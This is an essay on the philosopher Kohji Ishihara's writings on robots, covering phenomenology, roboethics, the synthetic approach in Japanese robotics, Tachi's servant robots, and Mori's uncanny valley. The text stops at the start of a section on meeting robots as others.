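# Kohji Ishihara on human–robot relations, phenomenology and care robots

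## Ishihara's work on robots and the ideas it starts from

Kohji Ishihara (石原孝二) is a philosopher at the University of Tokyo who works on phenomenology, the ethics of technology and the philosophy of psychiatry. Between 2007 and 2014, Ishihara also wrote a few texts on robots, mainly about why engineers, particularly Japanese engineers, want to build robots that resemble people, what relations people can have with these robots, and which of the problems they raise are new for ethics.

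Ishihara came to robots from philosophy. A staff page, the University of Tokyo's *ISHIHARA, Kohji*, lists a first degree from Waseda University (1991), then a master's degree (1993) and a doctorate (1996) from Tokyo. The doctoral thesis, *自己の現象学* (1996) ("Phenomenology of the Self"), dealt with modern theories of self-consciousness and with the philosopher Martin Heidegger. From 1997 to March 2008 Ishihara taught ethics at Hokkaido University, writing mostly about engineering ethics and how societies judge technological risk. Ishihara moved to the University of Tokyo in April 2008 and became a full professor in 2018, according to KAKEN's *ISHIHARA KOHJI*, the entry in Japan's national database of research grants. Around 2012 Ishihara changed subject, and the later grants and books are about the concept of mental illness, disability, and Open Dialogue, a Finnish way of treating psychiatric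 crises through conversation with patients and the people around them. A grant that runs from 2025 to 2027 is about human rights in mental health care.

### Phenomenology and the experience of other people

Phenomenology, founded by Edmund Husserl (1859–1938), is the philosophical study of how things appear in experience. Its basic observation is that consciousness is always consciousness of something. When we see or fear, there is something we see or fear, such as a dog. Philosophers call this directedness intentionality. In *志向性の論理* ("The Logic of Intentionality"), Tsugita warns against a common misreading, in which a physical thing causes an impression in a separate mind through the sense organs. On that view, another person's mind is a hidden cause of their visible behaviour, and we have to guess at it. Phenomenologists first ask how another person appears in experience at all.

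Embodiment is the thesis that perceiving and thinking depend on having a body that acts in a world. For example, a creature that can bend its knees sees a chair as something to sit on. If the thesis is right, a program without a body lacks something that intelligence needs, and engineers who want to reproduce human intelligence should build a robot. Intersubjectivity is the relation in which people experience each other as subjects and share one world. Two people on opposite sides of a table see different surfaces of it, but each takes for granted that there is one table and that the other person sees the side that is out of view.

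Empathy, in Husserl's sense, means experiencing another body as belonging to someone who has experiences of their own. It has little to do with kindness. Husserl's best-known account, in the fifth of the *Cartesian Meditations* (1931), goes roughly as follows.

Suppose Anna sees Ben reach for a cup. She already knows her own body in two ways. She can look at her hand as she would look at any object, and she also feels it and moves it from within. Husserl calls the physical body *Körper* and the living body *Leib*. Ben's body looks and moves like Anna's, and the likeness is enough for her to see it as a living body too. Husserl calls this pairing and insists that Anna draws no inference. He compares her to a child who, having once grasped what scissors are for, sees scissors as scissors at a glance from then on.

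Anna does not have direct access to Ben's experience. When she sees him reach, she takes him to be thirsty in something like the way she takes a house to have a back when she sees its front. She can walk round the house to see the back, but she can never experience Ben's thirst as he does. Husserl does not think this is a defect, because if she had the thirst first-hand, it would be her own and Ben would no longer be someone else.

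For Husserl, this is more than projection because later behaviour has to keep confirming it. Ben lifts the cup, drinks, and puts it down. As long as his behaviour remains coherent, Anna goes on experiencing a living body. If it stops being coherent, she comes to experience what is in front of her as something that only seemed to be a living body.

Chiba (1999), in *フッサールにおける「超越論的他者」の問題* ("The Problem of the 'Transcendental Other' in Husserl"), objects that this account never reaches another person, because Husserl starts from the self and so ends with a variation of that self. On this reading, Anna's consciousness has put the other person together, whereas a shared world needs a partner who helps to put that world together. This is a serious objection to Husserl's larger aim of explaining the shared world through empathy. It is less of a problem for the description of what happens between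 Anna and Ben, which one can accept without believing that everything starts with Anna.

### Roboethics, and what is new about social robots

Roboethics is the ethics of designing, building and using robots. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the term in 2002, and Veruggio and Operto (2006), in *Roboethics*, date its official proposal to a symposium at Sanremo in early 2004. They mean an ethics for the people who do these things, not a code for the robots to follow. They consider only developments foreseeable within about ten years, so they set aside robot consciousness, free will and emotion as premature. Their list of issues does include emotional bonds with machines and addiction to technology, presumably because a person can become attached to a machine that has no mind.

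In a chapter for Funk and Irrgang's *Robotics in Germany and Japan* (2014), Ishihara takes over from a 2005 paper by Veruggio a division of roboethics into six fields:

- economy: robots replace human workers;
- effect on society: people come to depend on robots, or become addicted to them;
- healthcare: the bioethical issues that arise when robots enter health care;
- lack of access: some people miss out on the economic benefits;
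- deliberate abuse and terrorism: people use robots as weapons;
- law: someone has to answer for what a robot does.

Ishihara regards only social effects and legal problems as specific to roboethics. The legal problem is that an autonomous robot moving among people may hurt someone, and it is then unclear who is responsible. This would get worse if robots became so capable that people wanted to grant them a moral status below that of humans but above that of animals and ordinary machines. Ishihara does not include healthcare among the issues specific to roboethics. On this division, a care robot raises fairly familiar bioethical questions, and it raises problems specific to robots when people grow dependent on it or when it acts on its own.

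Before the chapter, Ishihara and Tamami Fukushi had already made the case for treating roboethics as a field, in a five-page introduction to a 2010 special issue of the journal *Accountability in Research*. According to Okamoto (2013), *日本におけるロボット倫理学* ("Robot Ethics in Japan"), their argument starts from two changes. First, ethicists had mostly dealt with technologies that society had already accepted, but had begun to examine ones that were still growing fast. (Ishihara and Fukushi's notes give the example of a nanoethics group that had existed in California since 2003.) Second, robotics had grown so fast that it was no longer science fiction.

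In these respects, roboethics resembles the ethics of other emerging technologies, such as nanoethics and the ethics of neuroscience, but Ishihara and Fukushi argue that social robots set it apart. Unlike an industrial robot, which repeats a fixed task in a factory, a social robot interacts with people in the real world, often in the shape of an animal or a human being. It raises two questions that older technology ethics did not cover. The first is how the structure of society will change once robots take part in it, and how to evaluate that change. The second is how making such robots will change what people understand a human being to be.

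Ishihara later summarised the article slightly differently. *ロボエシックス基礎理論の構築* ("Building a Basic Theory of Roboethics"; Ishihara, 2012), the final report on a research grant, gives the first issue as safety and responsibility, and the second as the effect of social robots on human relations and human self-understanding. Ishihara grants that safety and product liability are old themes of engineering ethics, which social robots only make more complicated. This version fits the chapter, which pairs law with effects on society, and is probably the better guide to what Ishihara thinks. Both versions keep the question about human self-understanding, where the claim to novelty is strongest because people don't expect improvements in ordinary machines to change the idea of a human being.

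### The writings in order

Ishihara was interested in machines before he wrote his robotics papers. A grant from 2003 to 2005 paid for a phenomenological analysis of artefacts. KAKEN also lists two short pieces from 2005, an entry on the dispute between the philosophers John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus for an encyclopedia of artificial intelligence, and a German essay on witnesses, machines and human autonomy.

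"Reductionism in the Synthetic Approach in Cognitive Science and Phenomenology" (2007) applies Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence to the synthetic approach, the attempt to understand humans by building machines that reproduce human abilities. In a 2008 Japanese chapter, "Mind, Brain and Machine", Ishihara predicts that social and ethical constraints will stop engineers from building a robot with a mind just like a human's. In 2009 Ishihara and the philosopher Tetsuya Kono edited a Japanese volume on the ethics of technology, *科学技術倫理学の展開*. Ishihara wrote its survey chapter on roboethics, which he describes as a field that tries to identify ethical problems before the public has noticed them.

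A grant of 4.29 million yen funded Ishihara's main project on robots from 2009 to 2011. Ishihara worked with the Waseda roboticists Atsuo Takanishi and Jorge Solis, with Maika Nakao, then a doctoral student at Tokyo, and with the philosopher Bernhard Irrgang in Dresden. The project began from the worry that companies would soon be selling humanoid robots, but by the end Ishihara had concluded that this would take considerably longer. The project kept its focus on humanoids because Ishihara still considered the arrival of human-shaped machines in everyday life one of the most important ethical problems in the field. It excluded military robots on the grounds that the misuse of technology is not specific to robotics.

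In fiscal 2010 Ishihara also interviewed roboticists in Japan whose research stood out, to learn how they saw the relation between robotics and society. The interviews appear in KAKEN's *2010 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*. Much of what Ishihara says about robots depends on claims about what Japanese engineers are trying to do, and the engineers' answers would be good evidence for or against those claims. But the final report gives neither names nor answers, and the 2014 chapter relies on what the engineers had published.

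The 2010 special issue belongs to the same project. Besides the introduction, it contains an article by Solis and Takanishi, who found that researchers building humanoids and the robots' intended users had different ideas about the robots' likely impact. They wanted a wider range of social groups to help study that impact. Dutch researchers contributed a study of robot carers. In *Involving Interface*, Anderson, Ishiguro and Fukushi (2010) start from the idea that human thinking, including moral thinking, depends on bodies, tools and culture together, and apply it to roboethics.

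In March 2012 Ishihara gave a talk in Copenhagen on robots in the study of child development. Researchers can intervene in a robot's development in ways that would be difficult with a human subject, and Ishihara grants that this has produced interesting results. The danger is that researchers will come to favour whichever theories an engineer can implement. By the time of the talk, the project had also held study meetings on robots in research on developmental disorders, so the later turn to psychiatry was less abrupt than it looks from the list of titles.

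The last text is the chapter "Roboethics and the Synthetic Approach", which grew out of a workshop in Dresden on 11 and 12 November 2010. The programme, the University of Tokyo Center for Philosophy's *Future of Robotics in Germany and Japan* (2010), lists Ishihara as a speaker on the future of robotics research in Japan. KAKEN dates the resulting book to 2012, its expected year of publication, but the title page gives 2014.

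Very little of this work is about care robots. None of the books and articles that KAKEN lists under Ishihara's name has care robots in its title. Ishihara's writing touches on the subject in the worry about dependence and in the chapter's remark that engineers who care about human interaction will want robots that communicate with people and help them. Ishihara also brought together work by others, namely the Dutch article and a November 2009 workshop whose speakers included Takanori Shibata, who makes the seal robot PARO. A 2017 article on dementia belongs to the psychiatric work.

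Ishihara's chapter in Funk and Irrgang mentions neither Husserl nor empathy. In 2014 and 2015 Ishihara headed a project on whether people can know other minds by direct perception, which is close to the question Husserl was answering, but nothing in the project's title suggests that it dealt with machines. Anyone who puts an android in Ben's place in the cup scene is therefore making their own application of Husserl's account. This is a natural step because the account begins from likeness in looks and movement, and engineers can build both into a robot.

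### Ishihara's place in Japanese robot ethics

Okamoto wrote the 2013 survey in response to a complaint by Patrick Lin, one of the editors of the American collection *Robot Ethics* (2011), who had told the *Wall Street Journal* that he wanted Japanese contributors but couldn't find any. Okamoto replies that philosophers in Japan had been discussing robots since 1971, when Natsuhiko Yoshida published a book on the philosophy of robots, but that the discussion had gone unnoticed abroad.

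Okamoto's history gives Ishihara a separate section, as the example of a philosopher who took up the subject seriously and in step with Veruggio's project. Okamoto credits Ishihara with starting the 2009 project and stirring up debate through workshops, and calls the outline in the 2010 introduction very useful for understanding what the new field consists of. Okamoto thus praises Ishihara for describing the field, and discusses other people in the part of the survey on independent positions. They include Masayoshi Shibata, who doubts that robots could be full members of a human moral community, and Naho Kitano, who thinks Japanese animism leaves room for a moral community that includes them. This seems a fair judgement of Ishihara's work up to 2013, though Okamoto was writing before the chapter in Funk and Irrgang came out.

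Okamoto's survey also includes a Japanese author, Shōzō Ōmori, who linked robots to the problem of other minds. In 1981 Ōmori approached the question of whether a robot has a mind as a case of the general question about other minds. He suggested asking whether people could come to treat a robot as a being with a soul, as they treat one another.

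## Building robots to understand people, and whether robots can have minds

According to Ishihara, many engineers build humanlike robots to learn about people. In this synthetic approach, researchers choose a human ability, form a theory of how it works, and build a machine that works as the theory describes. They then revise the theory according to where the machine succeeds and fails.

Babies learn to look where their mothers are looking. A researcher might suppose that a baby turns its head the way its mother's is turned, and keeps doing so because there is often something interesting to see. The researcher could test this by building a robot with a camera, a movable head and this one rule. If the robot never learns to follow a person's gaze, the theory is missing something. If it does learn, the rule is enough to produce the behaviour, but babies may still do it some other way.

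Roboticists know about this gap. Kuniyoshi, in *Robotic Science*, points out that engineers can replicate a living thing without understanding it. Kukita (2013), in *人工知能、ロボット、知性* ("Artificial Intelligence, Robots, Intelligence"), adds that anyone building an intelligent robot must start with some theory of what intelligence is, so the builder's assumptions become part of the machine. In the 2012 grant report, Ishihara warns of a "constructive fallacy". The report doesn't define the term, but Ishihara presumably means mistakenly concluding that people do something a certain way because a machine can do it that way.

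The same report raises an ethical worry about robots in the study of child development. Research on how children come to understand other minds assumes a difference between living and non-living things. Ishihara thinks robots that develop as children do may undo this distinction, which developmental robotics itself relies on.

### Whether Japanese roboticists always worked this way

Japanese roboticists began to speak of a synthetic approach only in the late 1990s. The idea had reached science policy by the time Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (2006) published *人間を理解するための認知ロボティクス* ("Cognitive Robotics for Understanding Humans"), which called for a new field joining robotics with neuroscience, philosophy and social science. The field was needed, it argued, because we cannot understand the brain's functions in isolation from the body, other people and the surroundings.

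In his chapter in Funk and Irrgang, Ishihara argues that Japanese builders of humanoids had worked this way from the beginning, long before they had a name for it. His main evidence comes from Masahiro Mori, the engineer who later described the "uncanny valley", in which almost-human robots repel people. In 1968 Mori wrote that analysis was not enough and that "[m]aking humans is the way to understand humans". He thought this applied to an eye or a finger as much as to intelligence.

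Mori and Ichirō Katō of Waseda University had proposed a research project on artificial hands. A society for "biomechanisms" grew out of it in 1968, fifteen years before Japan had a robotics society. By 1973 Katō's laboratory had built WABOT-1, which a history of the laboratory calls the world's first full-scale humanlike robot. Katō estimated that it was about as intelligent as an eighteen-month-old child, and he hoped to build a "personal robot" that could talk with people and work in service jobs.

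Ishihara contrasts Katō with Alan Turing and Ralph Mosher, who were each concerned with only one side of a human being, the intellectual or the physical. In 1950, Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and has to decide whether it is a person or a computer. He hid the partner to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones, and saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. American researchers in the early decades of artificial intelligence (AI) made the same separation. Mosher, of General Electric, who had helped to develop a four-legged walking machine in the 1960s, focused on physical abilities. In "Robots that are Extensions of Man" (1970), he wanted machines to add to human physical capacity while people kept supplying the intelligence and judgement.

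The American separation of mind and body weakened when Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to build insect-like robots that walked and reacted to their surroundings without a central model of the world. In 1993 his group started on Cog, a humanoid from the waist up. They held that human intelligence depends on development, social interaction, a body in contact with the world and the combination of several senses, and they used Cog and other robots to study abilities such as the gaze-following described above. Brooks later wrote that when his group began, the only humanoids outside science fiction were at Waseda. The roboticists Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard think Cog made a greater impression than the Japanese robots because the Japanese work had no direct connection with AI. Ishihara replies that Katō had been interested in intelligence all along, and points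 to Katō's claims for WABOT-1.

The evidence shows that Katō wanted to build a whole humanlike robot when almost nobody else did, but it is less clear that he did so to understand people. Mori's remark is the best evidence for that motive, but in the same 1968 article Mori said that robots with a human appearance were "not our goal". Katō's own remark about the importance of synthesis dates from 1994, two decades after WABOT-1. Ishihara also concedes that the biomechanisms researchers studied living mechanisms to reproduce their functions, which is nearly the reverse of building something to understand it. Some Japanese engineers are closer to Mosher. Ishihara's example is HAL, a wearable machine from the University of Tsukuba that adds to its wearer's strength.

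Ishihara argues that someone who builds robots to understand people has to decide which part of a human being to reproduce, and that people can reasonably disagree about this choice on ethical grounds. This is his answer to the obvious objection that all engineers learn by building, so the label "synthetic approach" doesn't distinguish robotics from other engineering. He had raised the ethical issue in the title of a March 2010 talk, "The Synthetic Approach as a Roboethical Issue", which appears in the programme of a Tokyo workshop, UTCP's *The Present and the Future of the Philosophy of Technology* (2010).

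The motive is clearest in the work of Hiroshi Ishiguro, who has worked since 2001 with Kokoro, a company that began by making robots, especially dinosaurs, for museums. Ishiguro's androids are casts of real people, including a television presenter, his daughter and himself. He aims to reproduce "humanness", and through it to ask what humans are. In the Nautilus interview *How Human Is Human?* (2026), Ishiguro dismisses the Turing test as meaningless on the grounds that we have no definition of a human. He would rather build an android and see whether people feel a human presence. Kukita's point applies here too, because an engineer who starts with skin, gesture and eye contact already has a view about what makes something seem human, even without a definition.

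### Why Japan?

Until Cog, humanoids were developed mainly in Japan. Ishihara lists possible reasons, including religion, the structure of post-war industry, the way university laboratories worked, and comics and animation, but does not choose among them.

Another candidate is the *karakuri*, mechanical dolls that a clockmaker began showing in Osaka in 1662. Early Japanese roboticists liked them, and an article about them opened the first issue of the biomechanisms society's journal. But the historian Erich Pauer finds no direct connection between the dolls and modern robots. Katō also observed that *karakuri* were abstract and stylised, whereas eighteenth-century European automata were realistic. If such automata had shaped modern robots, one would expect realistic androids to have come from Europe.

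A more popular answer is that the Japanese feel at ease with robots because Shinto and Buddhism taught them to find souls in all things. Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), calls this "techno-animism theory" and rejects it. Kureha has ties to robotics, as Kureha's 2022 slides describe the paper as a product of a research programme headed by Ishiguro.

Kureha distinguishes believing that a thing has a soul from being friendly towards it, two attitudes that the theory conflates. There is some evidence that the belief is more common in Japan. In surveys, Japanese students were more likely than students in Britain, Ireland or the United States to agree that objects can have souls. But a thing with a soul is not necessarily friendly. In Japanese folklore, old tools that acquire spirits sometimes take revenge on people.

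The evidence on friendliness toward robots mostly goes against the theory. Bartneck and colleagues compared seven countries in 2007 and found that Americans were the most positive about robots. Haring and colleagues found Japanese and European students about equally positive in 2014. In 2009, MacDorman and colleagues found that Japanese academics were more favourable than American academics on a questionnaire, but the difference disappeared on a test of automatic associations.

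Two studies found that Japanese people liked *humanoid* robots more than Europeans did. That preference might help explain WABOT-1, but animism doesn't explain the preference well, because a belief that everything has a soul applies as much to a vacuum cleaner as to a humanoid. Kureha suggests that Christianity may put Europeans off machines in human form. The preference itself is uncertain, since a 2017 comparison found Americans more comfortable with humanlike robots than Japanese people were.

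The theory also assumes that the Japanese once lived in harmony with nature and later extended the same feeling to machines. Kureha cites historians who reject this account. Japan nearly ruined its forests twice before it industrialised, and it saved them by planting trees and restricting felling. Kureha suspects that the friendly image comes partly from promotion by government, companies and universities, and cites the anthropologist Akinori Kubo's argument that post-war roboticists, including Mori, used it.

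Kureha's case against the general theory is strong, but it doesn't quite settle the historical question, because surveys of students and the public since 2007 cannot show what moved a few engineers at Waseda around 1970. Kureha does show that we have little reason to accept the popular answer, and Ishihara's refusal to choose looks sensible. Ishiguro still gives a version of the popular answer. He told Nautilus that Europeans believe in human divinity, whereas the Japanese can feel humanity in natural things, for example at a shrine. This is useful evidence of Ishiguro's own outlook, but as an account of two civilisations it needs the kind of support that Kureha failed to find.

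### Dreyfus, and the charge of reductionism

The synthetic approach assumes that engineers can understand human abilities by reproducing them. Hubert Dreyfus gave the best-known phenomenological argument that the AI researchers of his day were attempting this in the wrong way. Brey (2001) explains that Dreyfus drew specific conclusions about AI from Martin Heidegger's and Maurice Merleau-Ponty's descriptions of everyday experience, though both had discussed technology only in general terms.

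One of Dreyfus's arguments is about relevance. A program with common sense would have to store an enormous number of facts, of which only a few matter at any moment. AI researchers proposed to solve this with frames, which are stored outlines of typical situations with the usual details filled in. A restaurant frame, for example, contains a menu, a waiter and a bill. Dreyfus notes that Husserl had already proposed such a structure under the same name. But the program can use the restaurant frame only if it has recognised that it is in a restaurant. To do that, it needs another frame to pick out the facts that mark a place as a restaurant, then a further frame to determine when to use that one, and so on. Dreyfus thought this regress showed that the whole approach was seriously flawed. People don't face it because they are already in a situation and don't have to work out which one it is from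 a list of facts.

Harry Collins read Dreyfus as an opponent of every possible form of AI. Selinger (2008), in *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence*, replies that this is a misreading. Selinger seems right, at least about the regress, which is a problem for programs that depend on explicit frames. Brooks's robots did not use them, and neither do today's language models, which handle everyday relevance well after training on very large amounts of text. Someone might still make the separate objection that such systems lack a body or a life in which things matter to them.

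Ishihara took up Dreyfus's critique in the 2007 paper on reductionism, published in Cheung and Yu's *Phenomenology 2005*. The later chapter reports the paper's claim in one sentence, which says that the synthetic approach can be roughly regarded as a kind of reductionism. Reductionism about the mind is the view that a mind is nothing more than the workings of simpler parts.

The method and the doctrine are clearly connected. If an engineer reproduces an ability with motors and software, then the ability needs nothing else, at least in that machine. But a researcher can use the method without believing the doctrine. Someone who doubts that machines could ever feel pain can still build a robot to learn how people keep their balance, and might build one to find out which abilities are hard to reproduce. So the qualification "roughly" is important. The chapter makes the charge in a note on Ishiguro,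 and it fits those who expect to reproduce everything about a human being.

### Ishiguro's view that nobody has an evident mind

Ishiguro wrote in 2009 that robots can reproduce the human mind. He also thinks that if we took such a robot apart, we would find only machinery and computer programs. He reconciles these claims by saying that the robot has no "evident" mind and that we project one onto it. He adds that human beings have no evident mind either, so an android can match us without having one.

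Ishihara classes this as a kind of reductionism, or as what the philosopher John Searle called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. The second label fits awkwardly, because believers in strong AI say that both the human and the machine have minds, whereas Ishiguro comes close to saying that neither does.

The argument has a gap. We would not find a mind among the parts of a robot, but some things are true of a whole system and of none of its parts. WABOT-1 walked, for example, though none of its parts could walk. Ishiguro needs a further reason to think that having a mind isn't also a property of the whole system.

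Projection is a harder problem, because projecting a mind onto an android looks like something only a creature with a mind could do. My own mind may be a projection by other people, but then the same question arises about them. Ishiguro himself doesn't seem content with simply denying that the mind exists. Ishihara quotes him as saying that he does not recognise the existence of the mind and yet "I feel the being of the mind", and that a human who neither believes in the mind nor seeks it will be a machine. This makes his view unstable, because that feeling is what an account of the mind has to explain.

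Ishiguro is still right that people respond to a thing's look, voice and movement long before they have any theory about what goes on inside it, and that androids are a good way to study those responses. His experiments can show when people *take* something to have a mind, but they could succeed completely without showing whether it has one.

### Can ethics settle whether robots have minds?

Ishihara distinguishes the ethical question of whether it is ethical for robots to have minds from the philosophical question of whether they can. He leaves both open in the chapter's main text, but in a note he repeats the 2008 prediction that social and ethical restrictions will rule out robots with minds indistinguishable from ours, and concludes that "the ethical perspective gives the answer to the philosophical question".

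As it stands, this does not follow, because such a robot could be possible even if nobody will build one. Many countries forbid human cloning, and nobody takes the bans as evidence that it is biologically impossible. If anything, the bans suggest that it is possible, because there is little point in forbidding what no one could do.

Ishihara may be making a more modest prediction, that society will never have to face the philosophical question in practice. The chapter contains evidence on both sides. Some Japanese roboticists would rather not give robots minds even if they could. But Minoru Asada, another leading roboticist, expects robots with some kind of mind to arrive one day, and Ishiguro has spent his career trying to reproduce humanness. For the prediction to hold, the restrictions would have to apply to every laboratory in every country and be enforceable, but an inspector could not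 tell whether a laboratory had broken them without knowing what it takes for a robot to have a mind. The prediction also covers only minds *indistinguishable* from human ones, so it would not cover the different kind of mind that Asada allows a robot might have.

A better argument for Ishihara's conclusion would start from the idea that having a mind depends partly on social standing, so that a robot has a mind only if people come to treat it as one of themselves. Ōmori suggested something similar in 1981. If this were right, social decisions about robots would help to determine whether robots have minds. But this is a substantial theory of mind, and Ishihara doesn't argue for it in the note. It would also make it hard to say that a society had wrongly denied a mind to some being, which most people would regard as a serious problem.

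In the chapter, Ishihara did not think the ethical problems were urgent. Following Ishiguro, Ishihara thought that robots with abilities comparable to ours were unlikely to appear soon, but that people's views about robot minds could already influence what engineers chose to build. Since then, robots' conversational abilities have improved much faster than their bodies. Ishiguro told Nautilus that his android double now speaks through a language model, that it is "more clever than me", and that students like talking to it because it can answer any kind of question.

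The public dispute about machine minds was mostly about software without a humanlike body. In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued in an essay that companies should not build AI that seems conscious, because people would believe it was conscious and campaign for its rights. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, had begun a research programme on the possible welfare of its models that April, and regards their moral status as an open question. Suleyman was asking for much the same kind of restriction that Ishihara had predicted, and his having to ask suggests that it will not appear by itself. His argument is about how AI seems, so it would stand even if no machine could ever be conscious. Anthropic's programme makes sense only if the question of whether machines can be conscious is still open, and a ban on AI that seems conscious would not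 settle that question.

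## Robots as servants, buddies, others and mirrors

People already use robots, talk to them and look at them, whether or not robots can have minds, so engineers have to decide what a robot should be to the people around it. In his chapter in Funk and Irrgang, Ishihara takes answers from three Japanese engineers. Susumu Tachi wants robots to be servants and warns against making them Others. Masahiro Mori contrasted robots as slaves with robots as buddies, and Hiroshi Ishiguro calls robots mirrors.

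### Tachi's servants

Tachi starts from the legal problem of who is responsible when an autonomous robot hurts somebody. In a 2002 introduction to robotics, he proposed three safeguards: safety intelligence, non-anonymity and the idea of the robot as a shadow. A robot with safety intelligence keeps track of where people are, predicts how it would move if it obeyed an order, and rejects the order if that would be dangerous. Non-anonymity means that other people can identify the robot's user, much as the police can trace a car's owner from its number plate. A shadow, which Ishihara renames a "servant", has no will of its own and stays under its user's control.

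Ishihara and Fukushi had already picked out Tachi's argument about safety intelligence in a note to their 2010 introduction, where they call it interesting.

Ishihara translates the Japanese word *bunshin*, which means a double or other self, as "shadow". The meaning matters for responsibility, because a servant is a second person who might disobey, whereas anything my other self does is something I have done. Tachi has spent much of his career on robots of this kind. In *Forty Years of Telexistence* (2019), he dates the idea to a morning in September 1980. In telexistence, an operator sees through a distant robot's cameras and moves its body by moving their own. With TELESAR V, which Tachi's group developed in 2011, the operator can also feel the texture and temperature of what the robot touches. If such a robot knocks someone over, it is fairly clear that the operator did it.

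Responsibility is less clear when the robot works alone. In Tachi's plans from the early 1980s, one person supervises several robots in places such as nuclear power plants, and takes control of one when it meets a task it can't manage. An identifiable person is still in charge, but may be looking at a different robot when an accident happens. Safety intelligence complicates this further, because a robot that can refuse an order is no longer wholly under its user's control. If it wrongly refuses an order to drag someone away from a fire, the blame would more naturally fall on the manufacturer than on the user, who gave the right order.

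Tachi's alternative to the shadow is the robot as Other, an autonomous robot with will and emotion. He thinks such robots would raise ethical problems as well as problems of responsibility. Ishihara connects this with the fear that intelligent robots would threaten human superiority, and with the worry about dependence.

### Buddies and mirrors

In the 1968 article, Mori wrote that people have an instinct to build buddies (*nakama*) for themselves by technical means, and he traced such robots back to marionettes. He thought a buddy should look human because it is meant to arouse affinity. Mori left buddies to comics and exhibitions, but Katō wanted to build them and called them "natural robots". Mori's slave robots are similar to Tachi's servant robots, but Tachi also requires an identifiable person to be in charge.

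Ishiguro's category of "mirror" describes what people learn about themselves from a robot, whereas "servant" and "buddy" describe what a robot does for its user. He explains the term by saying that building robots is understanding humans, so the person who learns is primarily the engineer. He told Nautilus that after making a robot copy of his daughter, he decided it would be better to copy himself, because he could easily compare the android with himself. Ishihara extends the idea to everyone whose understanding of human beings might change because of robots. A robot doesn't have to look human to have this effect; a factory arm could make a welder wonder which part of the job needed a person.

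### From what engineers reproduce to how people relate to it

Ishihara himself connects these relations with the synthetic approach. In his view, what engineers choose to reproduce determines what kind of robot to build. To reproduce and extend a part of human capability, such as lifting, they should build servants under human control. To reproduce the abilities that people use with one another, they will want buddies that communicate with people and help them. To reproduce humanity as a whole, and so find out what a human being is, they will want androids that nobody can tell from people.

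Ishihara treats the choice as an ethical matter because Katō, Mori and Ishiguro are each proposing something for other people to live with, and the public may want something else. If they disagreed only about method, their colleagues could wait and see whose robots taught them most. Ishihara therefore wants roboethics to address what kind of society and human relations people hope to bring about with robots.

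The ethical point seems right, but the scheme ties how people relate to a robot too closely to what its engineers reproduce. PARO, the robot seal, reproduces no particular human ability, but its makers intend it as company. The Telenoid, a small android from Osaka University and the research institute ATR, fits all three descriptions. A person controls it remotely, so it is a servant in Tachi's sense. It is meant for communication, like a buddy, and it has a minimal human form, with soft skin and a body small enough to hug.

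Another Japanese robot, the Sociable Trash Box, cannot pick up rubbish, so it moves and makes sounds to get children to do it. Its makers reproduced a capacity for interaction, as one would expect of a buddy in Ishihara's scheme, but here the people help the robot. The scheme describes what engineers are aiming at better than it predicts how people will treat their robots.

### The uncanny valley

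Mori's best-known contribution is a short essay from 1970, in which he imagined a graph of people's affinity for a robot against its likeness to a human being. An industrial robot arouses little affinity, and a humanoid with a head and arms arouses more. Affinity collapses when the likeness is nearly complete, and recovers only when it is even closer. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley and put corpses at the bottom. One of his examples was an electric artificial hand, which is uncanny because it looks almost, but not quite, like a living hand.

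Mori advised engineers to aim for the peak before the valley, where a moderate human likeness already produces a good deal of affinity, because trying for a closer likeness risks losing it. He also thought robots could create affinity without imitating people. Spectacles, for example, do not resemble eyes but can suit a face.

Ishihara thinks the big Japanese companies have kept to the spirit of this advice. Honda worked on humanoids from 1986 without announcing it, then unveiled the walking robot P2 in December 1996 and its successor ASIMO in 2000. These robots are shaped like people and move like them, but their faces are clearly robotic. Ishihara gives no evidence that the companies had Mori in mind, and they could also have chosen plain faces because they are easier to make.

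Mori drew his curve from examples and suggested a precise survey to map the valley. Maya Mathur and David Reichling carried out one such test in 2016, using pictures of the faces of 80 real robots. As the faces became more human, people's ratings of how likeable they were rose, fell and rose again, much as Mori had predicted. The same dip appeared when people played a game in which they decided how much money to entrust to the robots. This is good evidence of a valley for faces at first sight. But Mori also expected movement to make the valley deeper, and researchers cannot use still pictures to test that or to find out whether the feeling wears off after a month in the same room as the robot.

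Ishiguro's realistic androids seem to flatly reject Mori's advice. Ishiguro replies that the uncanny valley mattered mainly because it showed something mysterious about how people understand other people, and so prompted research in neuroscience and cognitive science. Mori had noticed this too, but he wanted to study the uncanny feeling so that engineers could design robots people would like. Ishiguro considers the feeling worth studying in itself, which gives him a reason to build robots that may provoke it.

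Ishihara asks whether it is ethical for researchers to build robots that make people uneasy, and leaves the question open. He is discussing robots as mirrors, which cause unease because people have long feared meeting their double. This fear differs from the unease of Mori's uncanny valley. An android that copied me perfectly would no longer be in the valley, but as my double it would be as disturbing as possible. Engineers therefore cannot answer Ishihara's question just by promising more lifelike androids.

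Unease alone is a weak objection to a robot, since people pay to see horror films. Whether people can avoid the robot matters more. A volunteer in Ishiguro's laboratory can leave, but someone who has to deal with an android at a tax office can't.

Robots can also disturb onlookers. The roboticist Michio Okada and the psychologist Koutarou Matsumoto describe an elderly woman in a park who held a tiny robot in her arms and gently pointed out the cherry blossom to it. The robot looked like a stuffed toy, so it was nowhere near the uncanny valley, but the sight was painful and it was hard to explain why. The philosopher Minao Kukita thinks we should take such feelings seriously because a moral action concerns the surrounding community as well as the people directly involved. This is a fair reason to look into the feeling, but not yet a reason to take the robot away from her, because the onlooker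 may simply be unused to the sight and would not have noticed a dog in her arms.

### Can people meet a robot as an other?

Tachi counts a robot as an Other if it has will and emotion, and it is doubtful that anyone had built such a robot when he wrote. *The robot as other* (Kanemitsu, 2019) starts instead from the person who meets the robot. It draws on postphenomenology, the study of how technologies shape people's experience of the world.

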